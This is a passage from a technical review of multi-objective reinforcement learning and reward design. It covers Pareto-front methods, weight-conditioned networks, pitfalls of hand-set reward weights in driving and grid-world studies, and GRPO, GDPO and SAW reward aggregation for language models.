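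Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move from repeated scalarised runs to methods that learn many policies at once. Their results on Deep Sea Treasure support this for small problems with non-convex fronts and deterministic policies. Their Four-Room results raise doubts about larger problems, because the method they recommend was the one that failed to run. They also found that the scalarised methods often discovered good solutions during training and later lost them. A designer could partly fix this by saving every undominated policy as it is found.

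### One network for all weight sets

Larger problems need a method that shares what it learns between trade-offs. The usual approach, as in CAPQL, is to train one network that takes the weights as an input, so the user can enter any weights later. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies this approach to trucks that must balance safety, time and energy.

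*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that takes the reward weights and outputs all the parameters of a policy network. Each set of reward weights gets its own policy network without further training.

Ambadkar and colleagues compared their single network, D3PO, with five other methods, some of which train many separate policies. Every method had the same number of steps in the environment. The table gives D3PO's lead over the best other method on each measure.

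| Simulated task | Objectives | Lead in hypervolume | Lead in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 12% | 6% |
| Hopper | 3 | 29% | 9% |
| Ant | 2 | 146% | 84% |
| Ant | 3 | 238% | 63% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 94% | 51% |
| Building | 9 | 22% | 2% |

The last row shows how hypervolume can exaggerate differences when there are many objectives. Hypervolume multiplies lengths along all nine dimensions, so a 2.2% improvement along each raises it by 22%.

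Adding objectives can also increase computing time. On the nine-objective task, three of the five rival methods did not finish within five days. Another method, GPI-LS, did not finish any of the tasks in that time. D3PO used up to 99% fewer parameters than the collections of policies, the largest of which had 200 networks.

The equal budget is fair, but demanding for methods that train policies separately. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that the original papers on two of these methods ran six to eight copies of the environment in parallel and counted the steps of only one. The results are therefore good evidence that a single network learns more from limited experience, but they don't show that it would still perform better if each separate policy had as much training as it needed.

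A single network can also end up behaving the same way whatever weights the user enters. On the two-objective Humanoid task, several methods learned one policy for all weights. D3PO did the same when Ambadkar and colleagues removed either the term that rewards varied behaviour or the step that delays the weighting. Sparsity, a third common measure, doesn't detect this failure. It measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions, and lower is supposed to be better, so a set with only one solution gets a perfect score of 0.

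The smooth Chebyshev method from Kubo and colleagues also uses a single network. On their eight discrete tasks, its average rank by hypervolume was 1.75, on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). A simpler version of the same idea came next at 3.00, and C-MORL, which trains separate policies, ranked 4.12. The lead nearly disappears when the methods are ranked by expected utility. The smooth Chebyshev method averaged 3.12 and the other five between 3.38 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error. One would expect this if the method's main advantage is finding trade-offs between the corners. On tasks with continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues could test only the simpler version, which tied for the best hypervolume rank among methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

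Another way to reduce computation is to train on fewer weight sets. Chen and colleagues trained their network and two strong rivals using only the extreme weight sets, which put all the weight on one objective, and the set with equal weights. For five objectives, that means six sets, compared with 1,001 in the grid. When tested on weights from the whole range, the two rivals did clearly worse than after full training, while the new method lost very little. The new method trains on a wide variety of reward functions, including many that aren't weighted sums of the given objectives, so it depends less on training with any particular weight set.

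The same property allowed Chen and colleagues to add objectives after training. They trained a simulated hopping robot on two objectives, then tested it with three and four, including terms such as jump height. The robot adapted to the new objectives without retraining, whereas most other methods would have to restart training. This result comes from one experiment on one robot.

### Exact fronts

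When the designer knows every transition probability and reward, no learning is necessary. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the deterministic policies at two neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in the action they take in just one state. An algorithm can therefore walk from corner to corner:

1. Choose any positive weights and find the best deterministic policy for them. This policy is a corner of the front.
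2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard those that another of them dominates.
3. Work out which flat faces and edges meet at the current corner.
4. Keep those that lie on the Pareto front, and add their other corners to a waiting list.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each corner on the list until none is left.

In the two-state problem, suppose the walk starts at (4, 8.5). Changing the action in one state leads to (10, 2.5) or (6.5, 8). The edge to (6.5, 8) is on the front, but the edge to (10, 2.5) runs below the front, so only (6.5, 8) joins the list. From there, the walk reaches (12.5, 2), finds no new corner and stops. It solves only one single-objective problem, whereas optimistic linear support solved five.

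With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the whole front. The corners are not enough when there are three or more objectives, because a mixture of Pareto-optimal policies can itself be dominated. Even in a problem with four states, three actions and three objectives, Li and colleagues found a corner that belonged to an edge of the front but to none of its flat faces. Their algorithm identifies the faces as it runs.

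For a problem with S states and A actions, the algorithm evaluates S × (A − 1) neighbours of each corner. With eight states and seven actions, that is 48 policies per corner, out of nearly six million deterministic policies. Li and colleagues tested problems with five and eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, and the algorithm found every face of the true front each time. Comparing all deterministic policies soon became impractical. In tests with four objectives, optimistic linear support also slowed sharply as the problems grew.

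These problems are still tiny. The algorithm visits every corner of the front, and the number of corners can become enormous. It also needs exact values, and Li and colleagues leave open how far errors in those values would move the front.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* extends the results to long-run average costs. It also gives a formula for reaching any point on an edge. The policies at the edge's two corners differ in only one state, so the agent randomises only there, with a probability that depends on how often each policy visits that state.

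The paper's example is a sensor with limited energy that sends measurements over an unreliable channel. The objectives are the receiver's accuracy and the energy used, and each corner of the front corresponds to a simple threshold rule for when to transmit. An engineer who knows this structure in advance can compute the exact front without solving a decision problem. Few problems have such a structure, but checking for one is worthwhile before starting many training runs.

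### Do the policies work in new environments?

Most of these tests train and evaluate the agent in the same environment. Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms on six families of environments that varied in features such as friction, gravity, body mass and maze layout. They changed the settings after every training episode, then measured each agent's front in a fixed set of test environments. A score of 1 means the agent's rescaled hypervolume equals that of the best front known for that environment. They could estimate this best front by training specialist agents in that environment.

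| Family of environments | Score of the best algorithm |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Lava maze | 0.37 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

In the lava maze, a specialist took the best route for each weight set, while the agent trained on many mazes wandered and sometimes came across the goals. Agents scored almost nothing on a Super Mario stage they had not trained on, although its visual features appeared in stages they had seen. None of the algorithms was designed for changing environments, so better scores may be possible. For now, a front measured in one simulator is weak evidence about the trade-offs available elsewhere.

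Teoh and colleagues also found an advantage to having a set of policies. They trained an ordinary agent on the hopping robot's standard single reward and compared it with multi-objective agents on that same reward. Several of the multi-objective agents did much better. The best weights put 0.84 on forward speed in the normal environment, but only 0.52 on a slippery floor, where they put 0.40 on torso height, which kept the robot upright. The ordinary agent had learned one way of moving and fell in the harder conditions.

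The multi-objective agents had some advantage because the researchers tried many weight sets in each test environment and kept the best result. The ordinary agent had as many attempts, but always used the same policy. To get the same benefit, an operator would have to know the conditions or be able to test policies in them.

### Interpolated and steered language models

Training a large language model once for each weight set would be very expensive. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called rewarded soups. It trains one copy of a model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters:

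θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here θ₁ is the list of parameters of the model trained on the first reward, and the weights sum to 1. Five rewards need five training runs, after which a user can try any of the 1,001 weight sets in the grid without further training. Joel Jang and colleagues used the same idea that year to adapt language models to individual users.

Tossing a coin to choose between policies always gives the average of their returns, but averaging their parameters does not guarantee average behaviour. If one driving policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy halfway between them may drive straight into it.

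Interpolation is exact when each reward falls in proportion to the squared distance between the model's parameters and the best parameters for that reward, at the same rate for every reward. The parameters that maximise the weighted sum of rewards are then the weighted average of the best parameters for each reward. Li and colleagues call the requirement that rewards be quadratic in the parameters highly restrictive and note that decision processes in general don't satisfy it. Interpolation is more likely to work when the copies start from the same trained model and stay close to it, but a designer has to test the result.

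The alternative is to train one language model that takes the preference as input, as the weight-conditioned networks above do. This requires training across many preferences, but the model can learn what to do at each of them, including those where interpolation would fail. Users can also state a preference in words. The robot controller that Yang and colleagues built in 2026 accepts numerical weights as well as phrases such as "run aggressively" and "run economically". It learned the trade-offs from recordings of several simulated robots, did better than earlier methods on most tasks in its benchmark, and adapted to a new robot from a small number of recordings. However, fixed templates generated its training phrases from the numerical weights, so the controller learned to match particular phrases to weights, which is easier than working out what a person wants from an ordinary request.

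### Choosing from the set

Once the set exists, someone still has to pick a policy from it. Teoh and colleagues write that the user can either look at the set and choose, or state a utility function, usually as weights, and receive the policy that maximises it.

Looking at the set works well for the vehicle, where the operator compares three pairs of numbers. It becomes difficult with nine objectives and thousands of policies, and Teoh and colleagues note that the full Pareto set may be too large to learn or search. Stating weights takes much less effort, but the user has to know the right weights, and computing a set was meant to avoid that difficulty.

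An operator can use a range of weights only to find candidate policies, then measure what each policy does and choose by the results. The operator can also apply one of the rules from the previous section to the finished set, for example by removing every policy with a safety score below 4 and taking the fastest of the rest. This works only if the set contains the right policy. A set of deterministic policies found with weighted sums would contain A and C but not B, so the rule would select C.

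The values shown to the operator are also estimates. When a set contains hundreds of policies, the tests have probably overestimated the value of the one that looks best, so the operator should test it again on new runs before using it. If it performs worse than expected, or if priorities change, the operator can switch to another policy in the set without retraining.

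## Why do hand-set weights miss the trade-off their author wanted?

Most designers choose one weight set, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the weights, rather than computing a whole set of policies. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had arrived at their latest reward function, and 92% reported trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked a similar question of researchers who had published work on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had started from a weighted sum and then changed the weights or the metrics until the car drove acceptably.

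Hayes and colleagues call setting weights by hand a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer sees only the policies produced by the weights they try, and stops at the first acceptable one. The paper's example is a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. One study trained the controller on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting controllers were better than the originals.

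A single number also gives the engineer little help in deciding what to change. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. With a scalar reward, the engineer learns only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. With separate values, they might learn that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The engineer can then ask whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or whether the weight on that risk was too high.

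Language models can now run much of this loop. The well-known method *Eureka* has a language model write several reward functions, trains a policy on each, and returns statistics on the best one so that the model can revise it. In one round shown in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%. Across the methods the paper compares, later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

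Automating the loop doesn't settle what the goal should be. In the same paper, 9 of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. Two raters are very few, but the scripts alone show that the benchmark's reward doesn't require walking.

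### A weight set in use

Companies seldom publish their weights. Twitter, now X, did so in 2023 for the formula that ranks posts in its main feed. The formula is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, one for each way a user might react to a post. This is a ranking formula and not a reward for a reinforcement learning agent, but it combines the metrics in the same way. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* quotes these weights, expressed relative to a retweet:

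| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 27 |
| Reply that the post's author responds to | 75 |

A reply that the post's author responds to has 150 times the weight of a like, but that doesn't make it 150 times as influential. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of such a reply. The like adds 0.05 to the score and the reply adds 0.15, which is only three times as much. What the feed favours depends not only on the weights but also on how common each reaction is and how much it varies between posts.

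Platforms also adjust their ranking weights often, and Twitter had already changed its published file once, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* X left the weights out when it released code in 2026, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports, so readers could see that a reply counts in a post's favour and a block against it, but not by how much.

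### Different scales

The effect of a weight depends on the unit of the metric it multiplies. Suppose an engineer changes the delivery vehicle's speed score from metres per second to kilometres per hour, which multiplies it by 3.6. Policy A now scores (36, 0) instead of (10, 0), while C still scores (0, 10). The speed weight at which A and C tie falls from 0.5 to 0.22. A designer who had set the speed weight to 0.4 to favour safety would now get A, the fastest and least safe policy.

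Reward scales are harder to judge when one reward arrives continually and another only once. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 point per kilometre and loses c points in a crash, which ends the trip. Staying parked scores 0. Driving also scores 0 on average if the vehicle crashes once every c kilometres, because the points it earns before a crash then equal the penalty. With a penalty of 100, driving scores higher than parking if the vehicle crashes less than once every 100 kilometres, even though the penalty looks severe beside 1 point per kilometre. An operator who wants the vehicle to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash needs a penalty of a million.

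Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten closely and could calculate the relevant returns for nine of those. Under seven of these nine rewards, a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes scores higher than one that stays parked.

They then worked out how rarely a car would have to crash for each reward to favour driving over staying parked, and compared the results with American crash statistics, including a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. One of the nine papers used a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the gap is very large for the others too.

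Low penalties can make training easier. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay still and never get the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer can then choose the final weight to reflect the desired trade-off and the temporary ones to help training. Designers who use one fixed weight for both purposes tend to choose one that helps training over one that reflects the trade-off.

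### Overlapping metrics

Two metrics can measure partly the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car. A collision damages the car, so the damage counts under both headings:

penalty = w₁ × (harm to others + damage to the car) + w₂ × (damage to the car + wear)

The weight on damage to the car is therefore w₁ + w₂. If both weights are 1, damage to the car counts twice as much as harm to others. If the designer raises w₂ to 3 to encourage gentler driving, it counts four times as much, although nobody decided that the car mattered more than people. The remedy is to give each outcome its own term, so that it has only one weight. (Leaving an outcome out altogether gives it a weight of zero.)

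A related problem arises with reward shaping, in which designers reward behaviour that usually leads to good results. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. These terms usually encourage safe driving but sometimes conflict with it, as when a car should change lanes to keep away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team reported that its cars did not take the best line around a track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

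Increasing the weight on a real objective, such as saving fuel, changes how the agent trades it off against the others, but increasing the weight on a shaping term can make the agent worse on every real objective at once. Some forms of shaping are safe, including some that provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they require the designer to keep the shaping terms separate from the true reward. Knox and colleagues found no such separation in any of the eight shaped rewards they studied closely.

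### Outcomes that don't follow the weights

Hayes and colleagues describe an engineer who wants to double the average output of a power plant. Doubling the weight on output generally won't do it, because the gain depends on the shape of the Pareto front. Output may not rise at all until the weight is high enough that a policy at a different corner of the front becomes the best one.

The outcome also depends on how the agent learns. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another, where an agent has to eat as often as possible. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Choosing these numbers requires balancing one condition against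 another, as choosing weights does, although they aren't strictly weights on separate objectives.

The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by how often the agents were fed. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. For 107 versions tested with four different algorithms, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

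A reward's success with one setup is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with another, at least in this grid world. A designer who switches to a better algorithm or changes the discount factor may have to tune the weights again.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues also gave the grid world to 30 people from four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, all with experience or training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and those who trained the ten best agents received a bonus. All the algorithms on offer could learn from a simple reward of 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added further rewards or penalties.

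When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards had a best policy that fed the agent as well as possible. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16, or 53%, would produce the wrong behaviour even with perfect learning.

The researchers also recorded what participants said as they worked. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One participant chose 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The ranking is fairly sensible, but with these numbers the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that keeps drinking at the water gets 0.3 on nearly every step. If it goes to eat, it gets 1 per step for a while, then becomes thirsty and loses 1 on every step of the walk back.

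Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. Most treated each number as a rating of the current situation, while the algorithm maximises the total. The crash penalties in the driving papers seem to reflect the same mistake, since a penalty can look large next to the reward for one kilometre and still be small next to the reward for a whole trip.

Booth and colleagues also looked at the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They report that 15 of them (68%) overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them too closely to one learning setup. Each of the 15 had rejected a reward that beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

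That test is easy to fail, because a rejected reward had to win with only one of the three algorithms, and by just four more fed steps in an episode of 200. The participants may also have chosen well for the algorithm they were using. The finding that 53% wrote an invalid reward is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. It comes from a single toy task with a one-hour limit, but real tasks have many more numbers to get wrong.

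### Checking the weights before training

A designer can catch some of these mistakes without training anything. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down a few complete runs, such as a successful trip, a crash halfway and a parked car, then adding up each run's rewards to check that the totals rank them correctly. The designer can also calculate how high a risk of crashing would be acceptable under the reward. Knox and colleagues also propose stating the reward for driving in money, so that all the metrics share a unit and an absurd exchange rate between them is easier to notice.

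*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison of rankings into a metric of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible runs. The result may mislead the designer if those preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

Another option is to learn the rewards from such comparisons. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better to train a model that produces a vector reward. Agents trained on the learned rewards performed about as well as agents trained on the true ones in benchmark tasks, and better in an energy management task and a driving task. The designer no longer has to write a formula for each objective, but choosing weights remains a problem, because the person judging compares behaviours under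 a given set of weights and must already understand what those weights mean.

### Adding up rewards for a language model

Developers increasingly train language models on several rewards at once, for instance one for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for staying within a length limit. The usual method is to add the rewards and apply Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. For each question, the model generates a group of G answers. Answer j receives the total reward

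R_j = r₁,j + r₂,j + … + rₙ,j

where n is the number of rewards. GRPO then calculates the answer's advantage, which states how much better it did than the group as a whole:

A_j = (R_j − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the totals are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

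*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing the summed reward loses information. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If two answers have totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the differences and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. When the other answer meets neither goal, an answer that meets both therefore gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal.

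| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The same division can cancel a designer's weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.25, and the model answers a question correctly every time. The totals then differ only in the length reward. The 0.25 multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, so dividing one by the other cancels it, and length affects training on this question as strongly as it would with a weight of 1. The same happens when every answer is wrong. The weights matter only when the answers to a question differ on both objectives, and with just two answers they matter only if they change which total is higher.

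An obvious fix is to skip the division, so that totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-use task described below. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as it did under ordinary GRPO, but it got the required format right 0% of the time, down from 76%.

### Normalising each reward separately

Their own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), calculates an advantage for each reward before adding them together:

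A_k,j = (r_k,j − mean of reward k in the group) / (standard deviation of reward k in the group)

A_j = w₁A₁,j + w₂A₂,j + … + wₙAₙ,j

A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions, so the sums don't grow as the designer adds rewards. In the two-answer example with equal weights, an answer that wins on one reward gets 0.71 and one that wins on both gets 1.41. The weights no longer cancel within a question. The units of the rewards no longer matter either, because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten.

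GDPO still can't distinguish some answers that earn different rewards. Liu and colleagues mention three answers that each have a total reward of 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. With equal weights, each answer's two advantages cancel, so their sum is 0, as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward taken alone but not for this sum.

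They compared the two algorithms on three kinds of task. In tool use, the model had to call external programs correctly and in a set format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so in a plain sum, correctness could vary six times as much as format. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five training runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%.

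Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They tested each model on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, and was more accurate in ten, tied in one and slightly less accurate in four. Its largest accuracy advantage was on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, where the smallest model scored 29.8% before this training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. All three models lost some accuracy on AIME under both algorithms, but their answers became much shorter.

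On four programming benchmarks, GDPO raised the average share of tests passed by 1 to 3 percentage points when it combined a reward for passing tests with one for length. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two algorithms passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Their results support this for secondary requirements such as length and format, but the gains in accuracy are smaller and less consistent. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models to rewrite instructions for image generators, uses GRPO for a single reward and GDPO for several. Both papers come largely from the chip company NVIDIA.

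### When one objective is easier

During the mathematics training, both algorithms reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A short answer is much easier to write than a correct one. Correctness recovered later, more fully under GDPO.

A designer who cares more about correctness would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The model clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

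They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, but simple arithmetic could also explain it. Suppose a long answer is correct with probability p and a short one with probability q, and let w be the weight on length. The average reward is p for the long answer and q + w for the short one, so the long answer scores higher only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than w. That is impossible with a weight of 1. With 0.5 the gain has to exceed 50 percentage points, and with 0.25 it has to exceed 25. Few questions may offer such a large gain. If so, the best policy hardly changes until the weight is quite low, however easy or hard each objective is to learn. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both may contribute.

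The remedy is to pay the easy reward only once the model has met the hard objective. In this case, a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct:

reward = correct + w × correct × short

where "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1. The second term multiplies the two objectives, so the reward is still a single number but no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length. A short wrong answer used to earn as much as a long correct one when the weights were equal, and now it earns nothing. The results on AIME for the same model were as follows:

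| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditioned reward and GDPO, the model became more accurate than before training and still wrote far fewer overlong answers. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers under both algorithms.

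Some increase in length is expected, because the model no longer gets any reward for being brief on questions it can't solve. Liu and colleagues overstate the effect of the conditioned reward when they write that it makes the model always maximise the more important objective first. With a weight of 1, a long answer that is correct 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, while a short one that is correct 40% of the time earns 0.8. The reward still favours the short answer, even though choosing it loses a third of the correct answers. A designer who wants strict priority needs a much smaller weight or one of the priority rules described earlier.

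### Weights that change during training

He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that GDPO creates a new problem because models learn some objectives sooner than others. Once nearly every answer does well on an objective, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but GDPO scales them up to the same size as the differences on objectives the model is still learning.

They illustrate this with four answers. On the first reward, which the model has almost mastered, one answer scores 0.05 above the average, another scores 0.05 below it, and the other two are in the middle. Only the answer that scored slightly low earns the second reward. GDPO gives this answer −1.41 for the first reward and 1.73 for the second, a total of 0.32. The answer that scored slightly high gets 1.41 and −0.58, a total of 0.84. The best answer therefore comes second because of a 0.1 difference on an objective that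 no longer usefully distinguishes the answers.

Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights at every training step. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean across the batch:

weight of reward k = CV_k / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

Suppose the first reward averages 0.95 and the second is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other three. If the whole batch looks like this, the first reward gets about 2% of the total weight, and the best answer ranks first again. The calculation needs only averages and standard deviations, so it adds almost no computation to training. These weights depend on how far training has progressed, not on the situation the model faces in use.

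He and colleagues tested SAW on a similar tool-use task, with these overall accuracies:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW helped in all four cases, but by about one percentage point at most. The figures average four evaluation runs, so they may not reflect how much results vary between training runs. On the larger model, plain GDPO did worse than GRPO, whereas Liu and colleagues had found it better on the same kind of task with an earlier version of the benchmark. A one- or two-point advantage for any of these methods may not carry over to a new setup.

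In this training, the model learned to make correct calls before it mastered the format, although the format sounds easier. A designer who wanted to condition the easy reward on the hard one could well have chosen the wrong order. SAW avoids that guess by measuring progress during training.

However, the spread of a reward is a poor guide to its importance. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is about 10 if the model succeeds 1% of the time, 1 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.1 if it succeeds 99% of the time. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 99% of the time and a helpful one half the time. SAW would put only about 9% of the weight on safety, even though the 1% of answers that are unsafe may be the ones the designer most wants to prevent. He and colleagues let designers multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities,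 which could correct this, but designers would have to set those priorities by hand.

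## Should the weights change with the context?

The weights should change with the context when people want different trade-offs in different contexts and the agent can tell which context it is in. This doesn't require several rewards, because a single reward can also depend on the context. Varying the weights gives the designer more numbers to get right.

### Why one weight set may not be enough

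Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) argue in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that an agent's priorities should depend on where it is. In their example, a car should put pedestrian safety first in a city centre. On a motorway, where there are no pedestrians, it can put journey time first, and in a construction zone it should mainly avoid uneven ground.

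The delivery vehicle has the same problem. Outside a school, with a weight of 0.9 on safety, policy C beats policy A 9 to 1. On an empty motorway, with a weight of 0.4 on safety, A beats C 6 to 4. A single set of weights would select the same policy in both places.

The right trade-off can also change over time. If fuel becomes more expensive, a shorter journey may no longer be worth the extra fuel, as Abels, Roijers and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

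Designers may also find one concrete case easier to judge than all cases at once. When they tune a single reward for many environments, a change that corrects the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. But even a concrete case can be hard to judge. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) considers experts who can't say whether a faster run is better than a safer one. It treats "incomparable" as a rational answer and infers a vector reward from such comparisons. The answer shows that the expert's objectives conflict, but not how to weight them.

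Animals seem to change their weights all the time. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues describe a region at the front of the brain that values food more when an animal is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty. If the brain compares the two on a common scale, their weights depend on the animal's needs. They conclude that this limits how well a single objective can explain animal behaviour.

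That conclusion is too strong, because the value of an outcome can change while the reward stays the same. In the grid world from Booth and colleagues, a thirsty agent can't eat, so a fixed reward for being fed makes reaching the water worth a lot to a thirsty agent and nothing to one that isn't. The brain signals could reflect changing weights, or changes in expected future reward under fixed weights.

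### One reward on a larger state

Vamplew and colleagues were responding to David Silver and colleagues, who had written that a scalar reward can represent "different trade-offs over time". Let c be the context, w(c) the weights for that context, and r(s, a) the vector reward for taking action a in state s. Then

R((s, c), a) = w(c) · r(s, a)

The right-hand side is a single number for every state, context and action. R is therefore a Markov reward on the larger state (s, c), and any standard algorithm can maximise it. This works only if the agent has access to the context and the next context depends only on the current state, context and action.

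The state often already includes the context. Rustagi and colleagues define context as a set of features of the state, such as the type of road. According to *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), other researchers have added the weights to the state, which makes fixed weights a special case. The paper is about how an agent could derive its weights from what it needs to survive. Even with such weights, hunger × food + thirst × water is a single scalar reward once the state includes hunger and thirst.

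According to the reply, fixed weights on the original totals are indeed not always enough. Suppose two trips have the same total speed and the same total safety, but one had a near miss outside a school and the other had one on an empty motorway. Fixed weights on the totals must rate the trips equally, while R can rate the first one lower. Splitting each metric by context, for instance into safety near schools and safety on motorways, gives the same result. R is then a weighted sum of a longer list of metrics, the form that Skalse and Abate's theorem allows.

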